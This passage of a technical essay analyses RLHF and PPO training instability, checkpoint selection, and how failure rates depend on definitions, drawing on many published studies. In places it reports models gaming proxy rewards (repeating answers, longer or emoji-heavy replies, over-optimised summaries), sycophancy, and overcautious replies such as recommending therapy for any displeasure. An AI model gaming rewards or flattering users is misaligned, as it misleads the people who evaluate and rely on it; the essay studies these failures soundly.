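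Some of this waste is unavoidable, since nobody can recognise a peak until quality has dropped, and a single drop may be noise. In the simulations, the rule reduced wasted compute from 34.5 to 26.9 per cent and stopped only 1.5 per cent of the healthy RLHF jobs. Ending RLHF jobs halfway wasted less, 14.9 per cent, but cut short 64.5 per cent of the healthy ones. These figures don't measure how much compute real runs waste, because the researchers built the simulator to make 60 per cent of RLHF jobs peak and then decline.

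### A record of tuning PPO

Lin and colleagues relied mainly on rejection sampling in their study of forgetting, but an appendix describes their attempts to make PPO work on the same 3-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses in their data, and they used a KL penalty, but runs could still fail. The model would suddenly refuse to answer or write incomplete sentences. They could detect this from a drop in average response length, broken-off sentences in randomly displayed samples, or a sudden fall in reward, after which the run was lost.

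In a search over the main settings, batches of 128 and 2,048 responses both made training unstable, so the batch size was set to 512, with two passes over each batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

As theory predicts, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching the highest reward possible, and the result was worse than at 0.05. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern across more than 20 independent runs. They don't say how many runs used each coefficient or how many collapsed, so we can compare settings but can't calculate a failure rate.

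The limit of 0.05 isn't general either. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO runs of 200 to 400 iterations at Meta, with KL coefficients of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. The effect of a given coefficient depends on how widely the rewards vary. If one project's rewards vary ten times as much as another's, a coefficient of 0.05 in the first restrains the policy no more than 0.005 does in the second. Meta's team also rescaled its rewards before applying the penalty.

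When Lin and colleagues examined the logs of failed runs, they found that the critic loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. They tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, without much improvement. Then they tried going back:

1. They saved the model after every iteration.
2. After a collapse, they returned to the model from three iterations earlier and gave it a new critic.
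3. They trained only the critic for one iteration, so that its predictions could improve before the policy changed again.
4. They resumed normal training.

Training still collapsed easily, usually after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the reward had risen much higher than before. Judged by their final checkpoints, both attempts failed, but the second was worth making for someone who wants the highest-scoring checkpoint.

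However, that success was measured by proxy reward, and the appendix reports no human comparisons for the restarted model, so some of the extra reward may be over-optimisation. The method also depends on frequent saving. If the policy is good for only a few iterations, a team that saves only every 200 steps may have no checkpoint close to the peak to restart from.

### Three seeds

Once they had chosen their settings, Lin and colleagues ran PPO with three seeds and kept the best model. They don't report how many of the three collapsed. To see how much repetition can help, suppose that 60 per cent of runs end in collapse, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of three survives is

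1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

or about 78 per cent. Most runs fail, but most projects get a run that finishes. A paper that describes only the best seed would make the method look far more reliable than it felt to the people running it.

Assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one run survives, because different seeds usually share a reward model, a set of prompts and a learning rate, and any of these could ruin all three runs. If the settings alone decide whether a run collapses, the three seeds survive or fail together, and the chance of a survivor remains 40 per cent. The results below 0.05 suggest that settings mattered a great deal in this project, so repeating a badly configured run would probably have been a poor use of compute.

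A run that survives may still not contain a usable policy. If 40 per cent of runs survive, 70 per cent of those contain a usable policy, and collapsed runs contain none, each seed has a 28 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of three seeds succeeds is about 63 per cent. Collapsed runs can also contain usable policies, which raises both figures.

### The best checkpoint before the collapse

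NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* reports the step and scores of the best checkpoint for each RLHF recipe, chosen "from its training trajectory before collapse". The researchers tested three stabilising measures: the KL penalty, averaging the loss within each response, and reward shaping. Reward shaping subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, divides by the standard deviation and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so that one extreme score can't dominate an update.

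The table gives some of the results. ArenaHard is a chat test with an AI judge, and style control adjusts its scores for features such as length and formatting. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition. The first three rows used a 7-billion-parameter policy model and the last two used a different, 8-billion-parameter one, so only rows with the same reward model are comparable.

| Reward model | Measures | Best step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
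|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, loss averaged within responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7 billion | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72 billion | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72 billion | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the smaller reward model, the measures kept training useful for much longer, and the ordinary ArenaHard score rose by about 4 points. But the last 400 steps may not have improved the model. From step 550 to step 950, the ordinary score rose by 2.1 points, while the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and the AIME score by 2.0. The extra training may mostly have produced answers that looked better to the judge. Elsewhere in the same work, RLHF with this reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer.

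These differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. Still, someone choosing by style-controlled ArenaHard would prefer the run that peaked at step 550 to the one that peaked at step 950, so a run that lasts longer doesn't always produce a better model.

With the larger reward model, the checkpoint from the run without any of the measures scored slightly higher on five of the six reported tests than the checkpoint from the run with them. Both were far ahead of the SFT model, which scored about 70 on ArenaHard. The text describes training with this reward model as already stable, but the caption mentions collapse here as well, so it isn't clear whether either run eventually broke down. A later breakdown would hardly matter to a team that only wanted a better chat model.

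### Choosing needs a different measure

Choosing an earlier checkpoint works only if the team can tell which checkpoint is good, and the training reward is a poor way to tell. In the hypothetical run, a team that chose by reward would have released the policy from step 800, which was worse than the SFT model, instead of the usable one from step 400.

The measure used for selection should therefore come from something the policy hasn't been optimising. Anthropic's split of its preference data is one way to get such a measure with little extra work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this split to test policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The held-out reward model's score eventually fell behind the training reward model's score in every case, though this happened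 later with larger reward models.

A team could keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out score, or stop when the gap between the training and held-out scores starts to grow. Either way, the team would miss mistakes that both reward models share. Bai and colleagues describe having people compare checkpoints as more rigorous. In their comparisons, the policies improved significantly during training, but the ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions.

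Their plots also show how early stopping can hide failures. The researchers stopped some runs early because training had become unstable, and the smaller models were generally harder to stabilise. The stopped runs appear as shorter lines, and without the note in the caption, a reader could easily assume the team had planned them to be short.

Meta evaluated *Llama 2* with several measures, some more expensive than others. The team decided when to stop PPO runs using evaluations on held-out prompts. It compared variants with its latest reward models, checked those scores against a more general reward model trained on public data, and asked people to judge the major versions. It had not seen the reward models and human preferences diverge, perhaps because it kept updating the reward models. But Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward models judged the responses than when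 GPT-4 did.

Stopping at the right point can also save time. Each iteration of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 400 iterations lasted about 37 hours, and stopping at 200 would have halved that.

When a run doesn't collapse, the choice of checkpoint may matter much less. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO, so these runs were not RLHF in the strict sense. They saved ten checkpoints per run and compared simple selection rules, such as taking the last checkpoint or the one with the highest validation reward, with a new rule based on rewards on the questions the model is least certain about.

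The paper reports that its rule consistently finds better checkpoints, but the results for models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are mixed. On one test of 500 problems, the checkpoint chosen by the new rule scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the last checkpoint for one model and 0.7 points lower for another. For the third model, the checkpoints chosen by every rule scored between 75.1 and 75.4 per cent. With only three seeds per setting, much of the variation could be due to chance.

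### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that, under some strong assumptions, it is possible to know when to stop training without measuring true quality along the way. They study environments with a limited number of states and actions, and treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward is a direction, and a policy earns more of that reward the further it lies in that direction.

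The proxy reward and the true reward point in slightly different directions. Suppose the team is confident that the angle between them is at most θ. At first the optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction, until it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies. It then has to move along the edge, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction.

The true reward's direction could lie a further θ away, so in the worst case the angle between the policy's movement and the true reward is φ + θ. If that exceeds 90 degrees, the policy is moving away from what people want. To rule this out, the team stops as soon as

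(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · G

where G is the gain per unit of distance when moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, the team stops when the proxy reward is rising at less than half of that rate. A more accurate proxy, with a θ of 10 degrees, lets training continue until the rate falls to about 17 per cent.

The guarantee holds only if θ is large enough. If the true angle is larger than the team assumed, the policy can, in the worst case, do as badly as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training. If it doesn't, the rule may stop training at a poor point, but it still prevents true reward from falling.

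In tests on grid worlds and other small environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases without the stopping rule, and in none with it. But using the rule lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops training when any true reward within the permitted angle might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

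Applying this rule to a language model would be difficult. The model's states are all the partial texts it could write, so a team could only estimate the policy's position from samples, which may take a lot of compute and give noisy results. The team would also have to estimate θ, for example from expert judgements of true quality. It would therefore still need an independent measure, but the rule would let it measure before the run instead of at every checkpoint.

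### Selection is also optimisation

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on some measure optimises for that measure, even if no gradient is involved. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true win rate of 55 per cent against the SFT model, and the team tests each one on 200 new comparisons. The measured win rates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate. The chosen checkpoint will therefore appear to win about 62 per cent of the time, although it is no better than the others.

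Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh comparisons solves this problem, since the new result will on average be the true 55 per cent. It doesn't correct a measure that is consistently wrong. If a second reward model also overrates long answers, it will tend to score the checkpoint with the longest answers highest, even on fresh prompts.

Using a test to choose among 20 checkpoints applies little optimization pressure compared with a training run, which may score hundreds of thousands of responses. But teams use the same tests to choose among checkpoints, then learning rates, then whole training recipes. After thousands of experiments, they have optimized for the tests too, so the tests are no longer an independent measure.

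Human votes are a better measure than a reward model's scores, but a team can over-optimise for them too. Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 is an extreme example, although it involved a specially tuned model rather than a choice among checkpoints. According to Lambert, Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The variant that earned this place wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the model Meta released ranked far down the list.

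Olmo 3's developers resisted that pressure. Lambert reports that they released a checkpoint with better scores on mathematics, code and reasoning instead of the ones that AI judges of chat scored highest. When developers use several kinds of test, a flaw in one is less likely to determine which checkpoint is chosen.

### Faults that every checkpoint shares

A team can only choose from the checkpoints the run produced. The reward for OpenAI's copying summariser favoured copying from the start. An earlier checkpoint would presumably have copied less, but the contractors would also have liked its summaries less, and none of the checkpoints would have learned to paraphrase well. When a fault grows along with the intended improvement, the team can't pick a checkpoint that has the improvement without the fault.

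A fault that no test covers is just as hard to avoid. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before it launched the GPT-4o update, so comparing more checkpoints on the same evaluations would have led it to a less sycophantic one only by luck. Even a test that covers the behaviour can miss a fault that appears on a few prompts if the team looks only at each checkpoint's average score.

Bai and colleagues had this kind of problem earlier in their project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Stopping earlier might have reduced the excess harmlessness training, but it would have left the policies with even less helpfulness training. They partly fixed the problem by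 training new policies on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

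## How much does the failure rate depend on the definition?

Whether a run counts as failed can depend on which checkpoint, measure and comparison the evaluator uses. The same choices change the failure rate across a set of runs, and a hypothetical example shows by how much.

### Twenty invented runs

Suppose a team trains 20 policies with RLHF from one SFT model, then pays people to compare every saved checkpoint with that model. For simplicity, assume that any checkpoint people clearly prefer has also kept its other abilities, so it is usable.

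| Runs | What happens | Last checkpoint compared with the SFT model | Any usable checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Break down early, before improving | Worse | No |
| 6 | Improve, then collapse | Worse | Yes |
| 4 | Improve, then lose part of the gain | Better | Yes |
| 1 | Never improves | Level | No |
| 7 | Improve until the end | Better | Yes |

Four definitions of failure give four different rates for these runs.

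| Definition of failure | Failed runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation breakdown | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |
| Last checkpoint is past the run's peak | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| Last checkpoint is no better than the SFT model | 9 of 20 | 45% | 23–68% |
| No usable checkpoint | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3–38% |

The two runs that broke down early count as past their peak because they were at their best at the start. Eight of the 20 runs collapsed, but 17 produced a usable policy. An engineer could therefore truthfully say that RLHF often collapses, while a colleague who only needed a usable policy could say that it mostly works.

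The intervals show how much chance alone could affect the observed failure rate. If the true rate were 38 per cent, a set of 20 runs would contain three or fewer failures only about one time in forty, and three or more would be equally unlikely if the true rate were 3 per cent.

The failure rate also depends on the length of training. If the team had ended every run before the six late collapses, only two runs would have broken down, a rate of 10 per cent.

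Counting checkpoints instead of runs gives another figure. Suppose each run saves ten checkpoints, and each late collapse ruins the last three. Then 20 checkpoints fail in the early breakdowns, 18 in the late collapses and 10 in the run that never improves. If all the others are usable, 48 of 200 checkpoints fail, or 24 per cent.

For a project that needs only one usable policy and can afford three independent runs, the chance of failure is

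0.15³ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 per cent. This figure is very uncertain, because cubing a rate magnifies any error in it. At the two ends of the 3–38 per cent interval, the chance that all three runs fail is about 0.003 per cent and 5 per cent.

Runs that differ only in their seed may also fail together, which would keep the chance of losing all three close to 15 per cent. Song and colleagues repeated some of their GRPO runs with three seeds, and at every learning rate that caused a collapse, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of responses.

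### The same runs with a different threshold

Changing only the threshold can have an even larger effect. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, 59 times to recognise invented answers to questions. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, but one recipe is rarely repeated so many times. They scored each run by its balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

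| Lowest acceptable score | Failed runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 59 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 24 of 59 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 30 of 59 | 51% |
| 0.70 | 46 of 59 | 78% |

An average score would not have shown how many runs failed. A larger model averaged 0.884 across 59 runs, well above the strictest threshold here, yet 12 of those runs scored below 0.70. Several of the 12 were close to chance, while most of the other 47 scored about 0.97, so hardly any run scored near the average.

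### Seventy-four mathematics runs

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few published counts of failed PPO runs. The runs trained language models on mathematics problems, so they were not RLHF runs on human preferences. The reward came from checking the final answer in some runs and from a critic that predicted whether the answer was correct in others.

Their test of failure uses only entropy, which it compares with the run's average over the first ten steps. A run has "collapsed" if its entropy falls below 0.35 times that average and "diverged" if it rises above 1.8 times. All other runs are "stable".

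The main comparison is between runs that updated the policy several times on each batch of responses and runs that updated it once.

| Group | Failed runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several updates per batch | 23 of 29 | 79% | 60–92% |
| One update per batch | 8 of 45 | 18% | 8–32% |
| All runs | 31 of 74 | 42% | 31–54% |

The 42 per cent in the last row depends on how many runs of each kind the team happened to make, so quoting it as PPO's failure rate would be a mistake. With the same failure rate in each group, the overall rate would be about 55 per cent if the first group had 45 runs and the second had 29, and about 26 per cent if they had 10 and 64.

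Among the runs with one update per batch, none of the 25 with 1,024 responses per batch failed, which gives an interval of 0–14 per cent for the failure rate. All eight failures were among the 20 runs with smaller batches, a rate of 40 per cent.

Those eight runs also used rewards that the team later abandoned. Four used the critic's raw score, which a policy could increase by writing shorter answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger batches or the better reward. All seven single-update runs with checked answers stayed stable, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 41 per cent.

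Li and colleagues acknowledge that the groups also differed in starting model, length limit and clipping range. They found that the failed runs with several updates per batch started from three different checkpoints, and that all eight runs with several updates and the final recipe's clipping range failed. This is good evidence that several updates per batch worked badly in this project. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates, and the intervals don't account for differences between the groups.

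### Runs left out of the count

The 74 runs are those that reached at least 60 steps. Li and colleagues don't report how many shorter runs they left out, or why those runs stopped. The shorter runs include all three with 16 updates per batch, the most aggressive setting they tried. If those three broke down, counting them would make the failure rate for runs with several updates per batch 26 of 32, or 81 per cent.

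A minimum run length can exclude short runs that were stopped for reasons unrelated to PPO, such as a typing error in the settings. But it can also remove the worst failures from the count, because an engineer who sees a run break down at step 40 will usually stop it. In the invented set, a minimum length might exclude the two early breakdowns. The breakdown rate would then fall from 40 per cent to 33, and the share of runs with no usable checkpoint from 15 per cent to 6.

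### Stable runs that got worse

The entropy test also passes runs whose accuracy fell, as Li and colleagues point out. Four of their runs used the critic's score as the reward, with varying corrections for its bias towards short answers. All four counted as stable, but three ended with lower accuracy on AIME 2026 than the starting policy. The starting policy scored 21.2 per cent, and the four runs ended at 17.1, 22.1, 19.6 and 16.2 per cent.

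The run with the lowest final score had earlier reached 29.2 per cent, the highest AIME score in the paper. By step 250, the model was stating its answer about 68 times per response, up from fewer than two at the start, while its entropy had hardly changed. The run therefore counts as stable if judged by entropy, as a failure if judged by its last checkpoint, and perhaps as the best run if judged by its peak score.

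Judging every run by its last test score would also be unreliable, because those scores are noisy. Two of the three runs with the paper's recommended reward ended at 20.0 per cent, also below the starting score. Each test had 240 answers, so the gap was only about three correct answers. All three runs were slightly above the starting score when averaged over their last ten tests.

Noise affects the count of runs past their peak even more. If a run's quality never changes and the team tests it 31 times, the last score will be the highest only about one time in 31. Without a margin for noise, the definition would count about 97 per cent of such runs as past their peak.

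The failure rate also depends on the chosen entropy threshold. In the three recommended runs, entropy fell from 0.32 to 0.21 or 0.22, about two-thirds of its starting value. A cut-off of 0.7 times the starting value, instead of 0.35 times, would have classed all three as collapsed.

### Other published counts

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) provides a smaller count that does come from RLHF. It repeats OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, with reward models trained on human comparisons. The paper reports PPO runs with four seeds at each of three model sizes, including the runs that failed.

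Two of the four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model were over-optimised. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. One policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. The researchers write that nothing was wrong with these runs from the point of view of optimisation, because both had achieved a higher reward.

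Over-optimisation affected 2 of 12 runs, or 17 per cent (interval 2–48 per cent), and a count of optimisation breakdowns would miss both. The 17 per cent figure combines different settings. Over-optimisation affected 2 of the 4 runs with the smallest model (7–93 per cent) and none of the 8 runs with the two larger models (0–37 per cent).

The weak reward model may explain the difference. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the larger sizes. More seeds would help measure how often the small model fails, but wouldn't correct its reward.

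Some published rates are based on even fewer runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, describes three runs of one recipe, two of which scored about 76 and one 68.7, and concludes that "roughly one run in three" ends up about 8 points low. One failure in three runs is compatible with any true rate from 1 to 91 per cent. Its broader conclusion, that a difference between single runs is unreliable, is much safer.

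The failure rate can also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic 20 times. The model did similarly well at the task in every run, but in 10 of them it ended up admitting its failures less often than before training.

The number of failures can depend on timing even when the measure and threshold stay the same. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on robot control, defines collapse as a task's success rate falling below half its starting value. It reports separate counts for tasks that were below that threshold on average over the last five tests, in two consecutive tests, or in any test. It also notes that runs cut short had fewer opportunities to collapse.

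The run with the deepest dip in safety score may not have the worst final result. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, the run that ended less safe than it began dipped less than another run, whose safety score fell to 0.429.

### The least a paper should report

Choi and colleagues examined 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. None of the models' descriptions included a failure rate, and only three included results from more than one training run. The researchers propose a "recipe card" on which developers would report how many runs they made and how many missed a stated standard.

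Most of their proposal would work for RLHF, although the card would also need to explain how the team chose its checkpoint. For a failure rate to be comparable with another, a paper should report at least:

1. **The recipe.** This includes the starting model, data, reward, algorithm and settings, with a separate count for each combination.
2. **The test of failure.** The team should choose the measure, threshold and comparison before the first run.
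3. **The timing.** Readers need to know how long the runs lasted, which checkpoint the team tested and how it chose that checkpoint. The data used for choosing should be separate from the data used for the test.
4. **All the runs started.** The total should include runs that someone stopped or discarded, with the reason for any exclusion.
5. **The number that failed.** An interval should accompany the rate, and the paper should say if the runs shared a reward model or anything else that could make them fail together.

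Reporting runs that a team has already made requires no extra training. Showing that failures are rare can require a lot. If a recipe fails at rate ε, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is

(1 − ε)ᴺ

If a recipe fails 10 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs first drops below 10 per cent at N = 22. A team therefore needs at least 22 runs without a failure to claim, with 90 per cent confidence, that its recipe fails no more than 10 per cent of the time. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, it needs at least 459.

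That was practical for Choi and colleagues, whose smallest model took seconds to train. One PPO run by Li and colleagues, with a 4-billion-parameter model, took 388 GPU-hours, so 22 such runs would take about 8,500. Few teams will use that much compute to measure a failure rate, but the others can still publish the counts they have, with wide intervals.

The table applies the list to two accounts of RLHF. The second is the record of tuning PPO by Lin and colleagues.

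| Item | Huang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Same PPO settings at three model sizes | Several KL coefficients, with no count for each |
| Test of failure | No threshold; two runs described as over-optimised | Sudden drop in reward or length; no threshold |
| Timing | Final checkpoint, after a million responses | Collapse at any point in the run |
| Runs started | 12, with four seeds per size | More than 20, then three with the final settings |
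| Runs that failed | 2 | Not reported |

The first account lets readers calculate a failure rate for each model size, but four seeds per size are too few for a precise estimate. It reports no over-optimised runs at the largest size, yet the true rate there could still be as high as 60 per cent. The second account doesn't give the number of collapses, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

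## Why do industry and academic reports disagree about the stability of PPO?

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adopted PPO "to stabilize RL training". A year later, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, argued that PPO may be one of the reasons RLHF is unstable, and proposed a method without it. Both groups were training language models on human preferences, and their results differ much less than their descriptions of PPO do.

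### What the company papers report

In the main text of the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI gives instability as a reason for not using a 175-billion-parameter reward model, and in an appendix it describes instability in PPO itself. Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ for the policies with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. When they left out the ordinary text prediction normally mixed into InstructGPT's updates, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

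That limit is in the middle of the range on the team's logarithmic scale. If the learning rates were evenly spaced on that scale, a little under half of those runs diverged. The appendix doesn't give the number of runs or a definition of "diverged".

Runs that mixed in text prediction were less sensitive to the learning rate. For the 175-billion-parameter policy, OpenAI was able to try only two learning rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶. Both are well below the rates at which the smaller policies failed, so the lack of reported failures at 175 billion parameters is weak evidence that PPO is more stable at that size.

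Anthropic's clearest statement about instability is a figure caption about runs that the team stopped early. The paper also has a section on the "robustness" of RLHF, but that section is about over-optimisation, and a reader could easily mistake its results for evidence on stability.

Meta's *Llama 2* paper describes reinforcement learning as "known for its instability" but reports that it proved highly effective. The paper doesn't say how many PPO runs failed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* discloses more about failure by listing the best checkpoint of each recipe "before collapse".

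These companies mostly describe models that turned out well, and mention the difficulties in appendices and captions. None of them claims that PPO is stable under all settings.

### Where the academic claim comes from

Mukobi and colleagues call policy-gradient methods such as PPO "notoriously complicated and unstable" and cite two earlier works. One is a 2019 paper by Choshen and colleagues, which other papers also cite for this claim, but it is about machine translation and studies older algorithms than PPO. Its main criticism is that reinforcement learning is likely to improve a translation model only where the model is already close to producing the right translation. That is a reason to expect weak learning, but it isn't evidence that PPO makes large language models collapse.

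The other citation, to StackLLaMA, is more relevant. StackLLaMA is Hugging Face's 2023 guide to training LLaMA with RLHF on Stack Exchange answers. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and training software.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source program for RLHF training. It states without citing a source that PPO "can be prone to instability" with large language models, and lists eleven techniques the program uses to stabilize it. For these techniques, it cites a 2020 study of PPO by Engstrom and colleagues, which used simulated control tasks rather than language models.

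These citations show how a claim about one kind of model can come to be accepted about another, but they don't show that the claim is false. Warnings about PPO also don't come only from universities, since several of OpenRLHF's developers worked at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

### Searching for settings and using them

The best evidence in *SuperHF* comes from about 100 training runs of LLaMA-7B with different settings, using either RLHF or the paper's own method, also called SuperHF. This method resembles the rejection sampling that Lin and colleagues used, with an added penalty for moving away from the original model. The loss exploded in 37 per cent of the RLHF runs and in none of the SuperHF runs.

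The figure's caption doesn't give the number of runs, out of 100, that used each method. The published percentages would fit about 60 RLHF runs. With that many runs, the 95 per cent interval around 37 per cent would be roughly 25 to 50 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the training with 20 seeds, using the best settings they had found. RLHF raised the average reward, and its results varied about as much as SuperHF's. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 runs failed, and an interval around an average can hide one or two bad ones. But if a third or more had exploded, the two methods' results would hardly have varied by similar amounts.

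So the same team found PPO unstable while searching for settings and fairly stable once it had found them. OpenAI's appendix has the same pattern. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work, didn't search for settings and used one learning rate throughout.

| Work | While searching for settings | With the chosen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | All smaller policies above a certain learning rate diverged, without mixed-in text prediction | No divergence reported |
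| Mukobi and colleagues | 37% of RLHF runs diverged | About as steady as SuperHF over 20 seeds |
| Huang and colleagues | No search | 2 of 12 runs over-optimised, no breakdown reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Not reported | Smooth curves, number of seeds not given |

Much of the disagreement arises because companies report on finished models, which are in the right-hand column, while the most striking academic figure, 37 per cent, comes from the middle one. That figure also depends on which settings the researchers tried.

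The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. In the *SuperHF* search, 37 per cent of the RLHF runs failed if failure means an exploding loss, and 85 per cent failed if it means that the reward didn't rise. In about half of the runs, the loss didn't explode but the reward didn't rise either.

The tuned models might count as failures under a third definition. They earned more reward when they started from an instruction-tuned model, but when GPT-4 compared responses from eight models, both RLHF models it judged did worse than before RLHF. The researchers suspect over-optimisation.

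### An open run that worked

OpenRLHF's test run shows that PPO can also run smoothly outside the companies best known for it. Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 80,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 200,000 comparisons from public datasets. Reward rose steadily, while the KL divergence and the loss stayed stable.

GPT-4 rated the trained policy above the SFT model 63.5 per cent of the time on 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points (a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 71 per cent). The policy was therefore probably better than the SFT model, at least as judged by GPT-4. However, GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers, and the comparison doesn't correct for length.

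The developers had chosen cautious settings. Their learning rate for the policy was 5 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixteenth of the rate above which OpenAI's smaller models diverged. OpenAI's limit may not apply to Llama 2, but the gap suggests that the learning rate was some way below the point where training would diverge. They also trained the critic for a while before updating the policy, and gave the critic a learning rate 18 times the policy's.

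One smooth run shows that PPO can work on public data with open software, but not how often it does. People who have built PPO software also have a good reason to publish a run that went well.

Another open project had success with PPO in the same period. According to Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post in a newsletter on AI, PPO training moved a model called Starling Beta up ten places on Chatbot Arena. The model's developers had started from a chat model that another organisation had already fine-tuned.

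### The cost of tuning

If most of the instability appears during the search for settings, a team that can search longer should end up with steadier runs. Mukobi and colleagues describe such a search in unusual detail. They began with TRL, an open-source training library, and settings that had worked for StackLLaMA. These didn't transfer well to their data, and getting acceptable results took many months and hundreds of runs.

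"SuperHF: Supervised Iterative Learning from Human Feedback" tuned PPO mainly by changing the batch size, the KL coefficient and the learning rate. Rescaling the rewards helped, but several other changes made no noticeable difference, including shifting the average reward of each batch to zero. The paper's own method, SuperHF, worked well almost immediately, although each run took about six times as long as a PPO run.

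OpenRLHF's timings show roughly how much computing such a search takes. Its program took 471 seconds to process 1,024 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs. At that rate, a single pass over 80,000 prompts would take about 10 hours, or 160 GPU-hours, and a hundred such runs would take about 16,000 GPU-hours. With the competing program that Hu and colleagues tested, each run would take nearly twice as long. A large company can provide that much computing more easily than a university group, which may have to stop with settings that barely work.

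*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO in every comparison, and attributed this partly to large batches and rescaled advantages. This suggests that some earlier comparisons tested PPO with poor settings. The results show how well PPO can perform, but they don't measure how often its runs collapse.

The effect of tuning on stability is well supported, because *SuperHF* reports it within one project. The idea that companies had steadier runs because they tuned more is more of a guess, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't report how many runs they made, and Ouyang and colleagues had to limit their tuning at the largest model size.

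### A better starting model

Companies may also have had less trouble with PPO because they started from better models. *Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. PPO's safeguards were designed for policies that may start untrained and whose updates are large and noisy. A fine-tuned language model already gives most of its probability to sensible text, so the paper argues that many of these safeguards are unnecessary in RLHF. It reports good results from simpler algorithms related to REINFORCE.

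Mukobi and colleagues tested this more directly by training three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. RLHF didn't significantly raise the reward when it started from plain LLaMA, but it raised the reward much more when it started from a version already trained on about 12,000 example instructions and answers.

The third version had learned from nearly 50,000 responses that people had preferred, and it scored higher than the instruction-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, but RLHF improved it only slightly. A higher starting score therefore doesn't guarantee a larger gain. These results measure how much the policy learned, and the researchers don't report whether the loss exploded more often from one starting model than from another.

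Anthropic's smaller models were less stable, but Bai and colleagues suggest a reason that has little to do with size itself. They had trained all their reward models on text from a 52-billion-parameter model. Smaller policies wrote quite different text, so the reward models were scoring responses unlike their training data. If that explanation is right, training the reward model on comparisons between a small policy's own responses might make that policy more stable.

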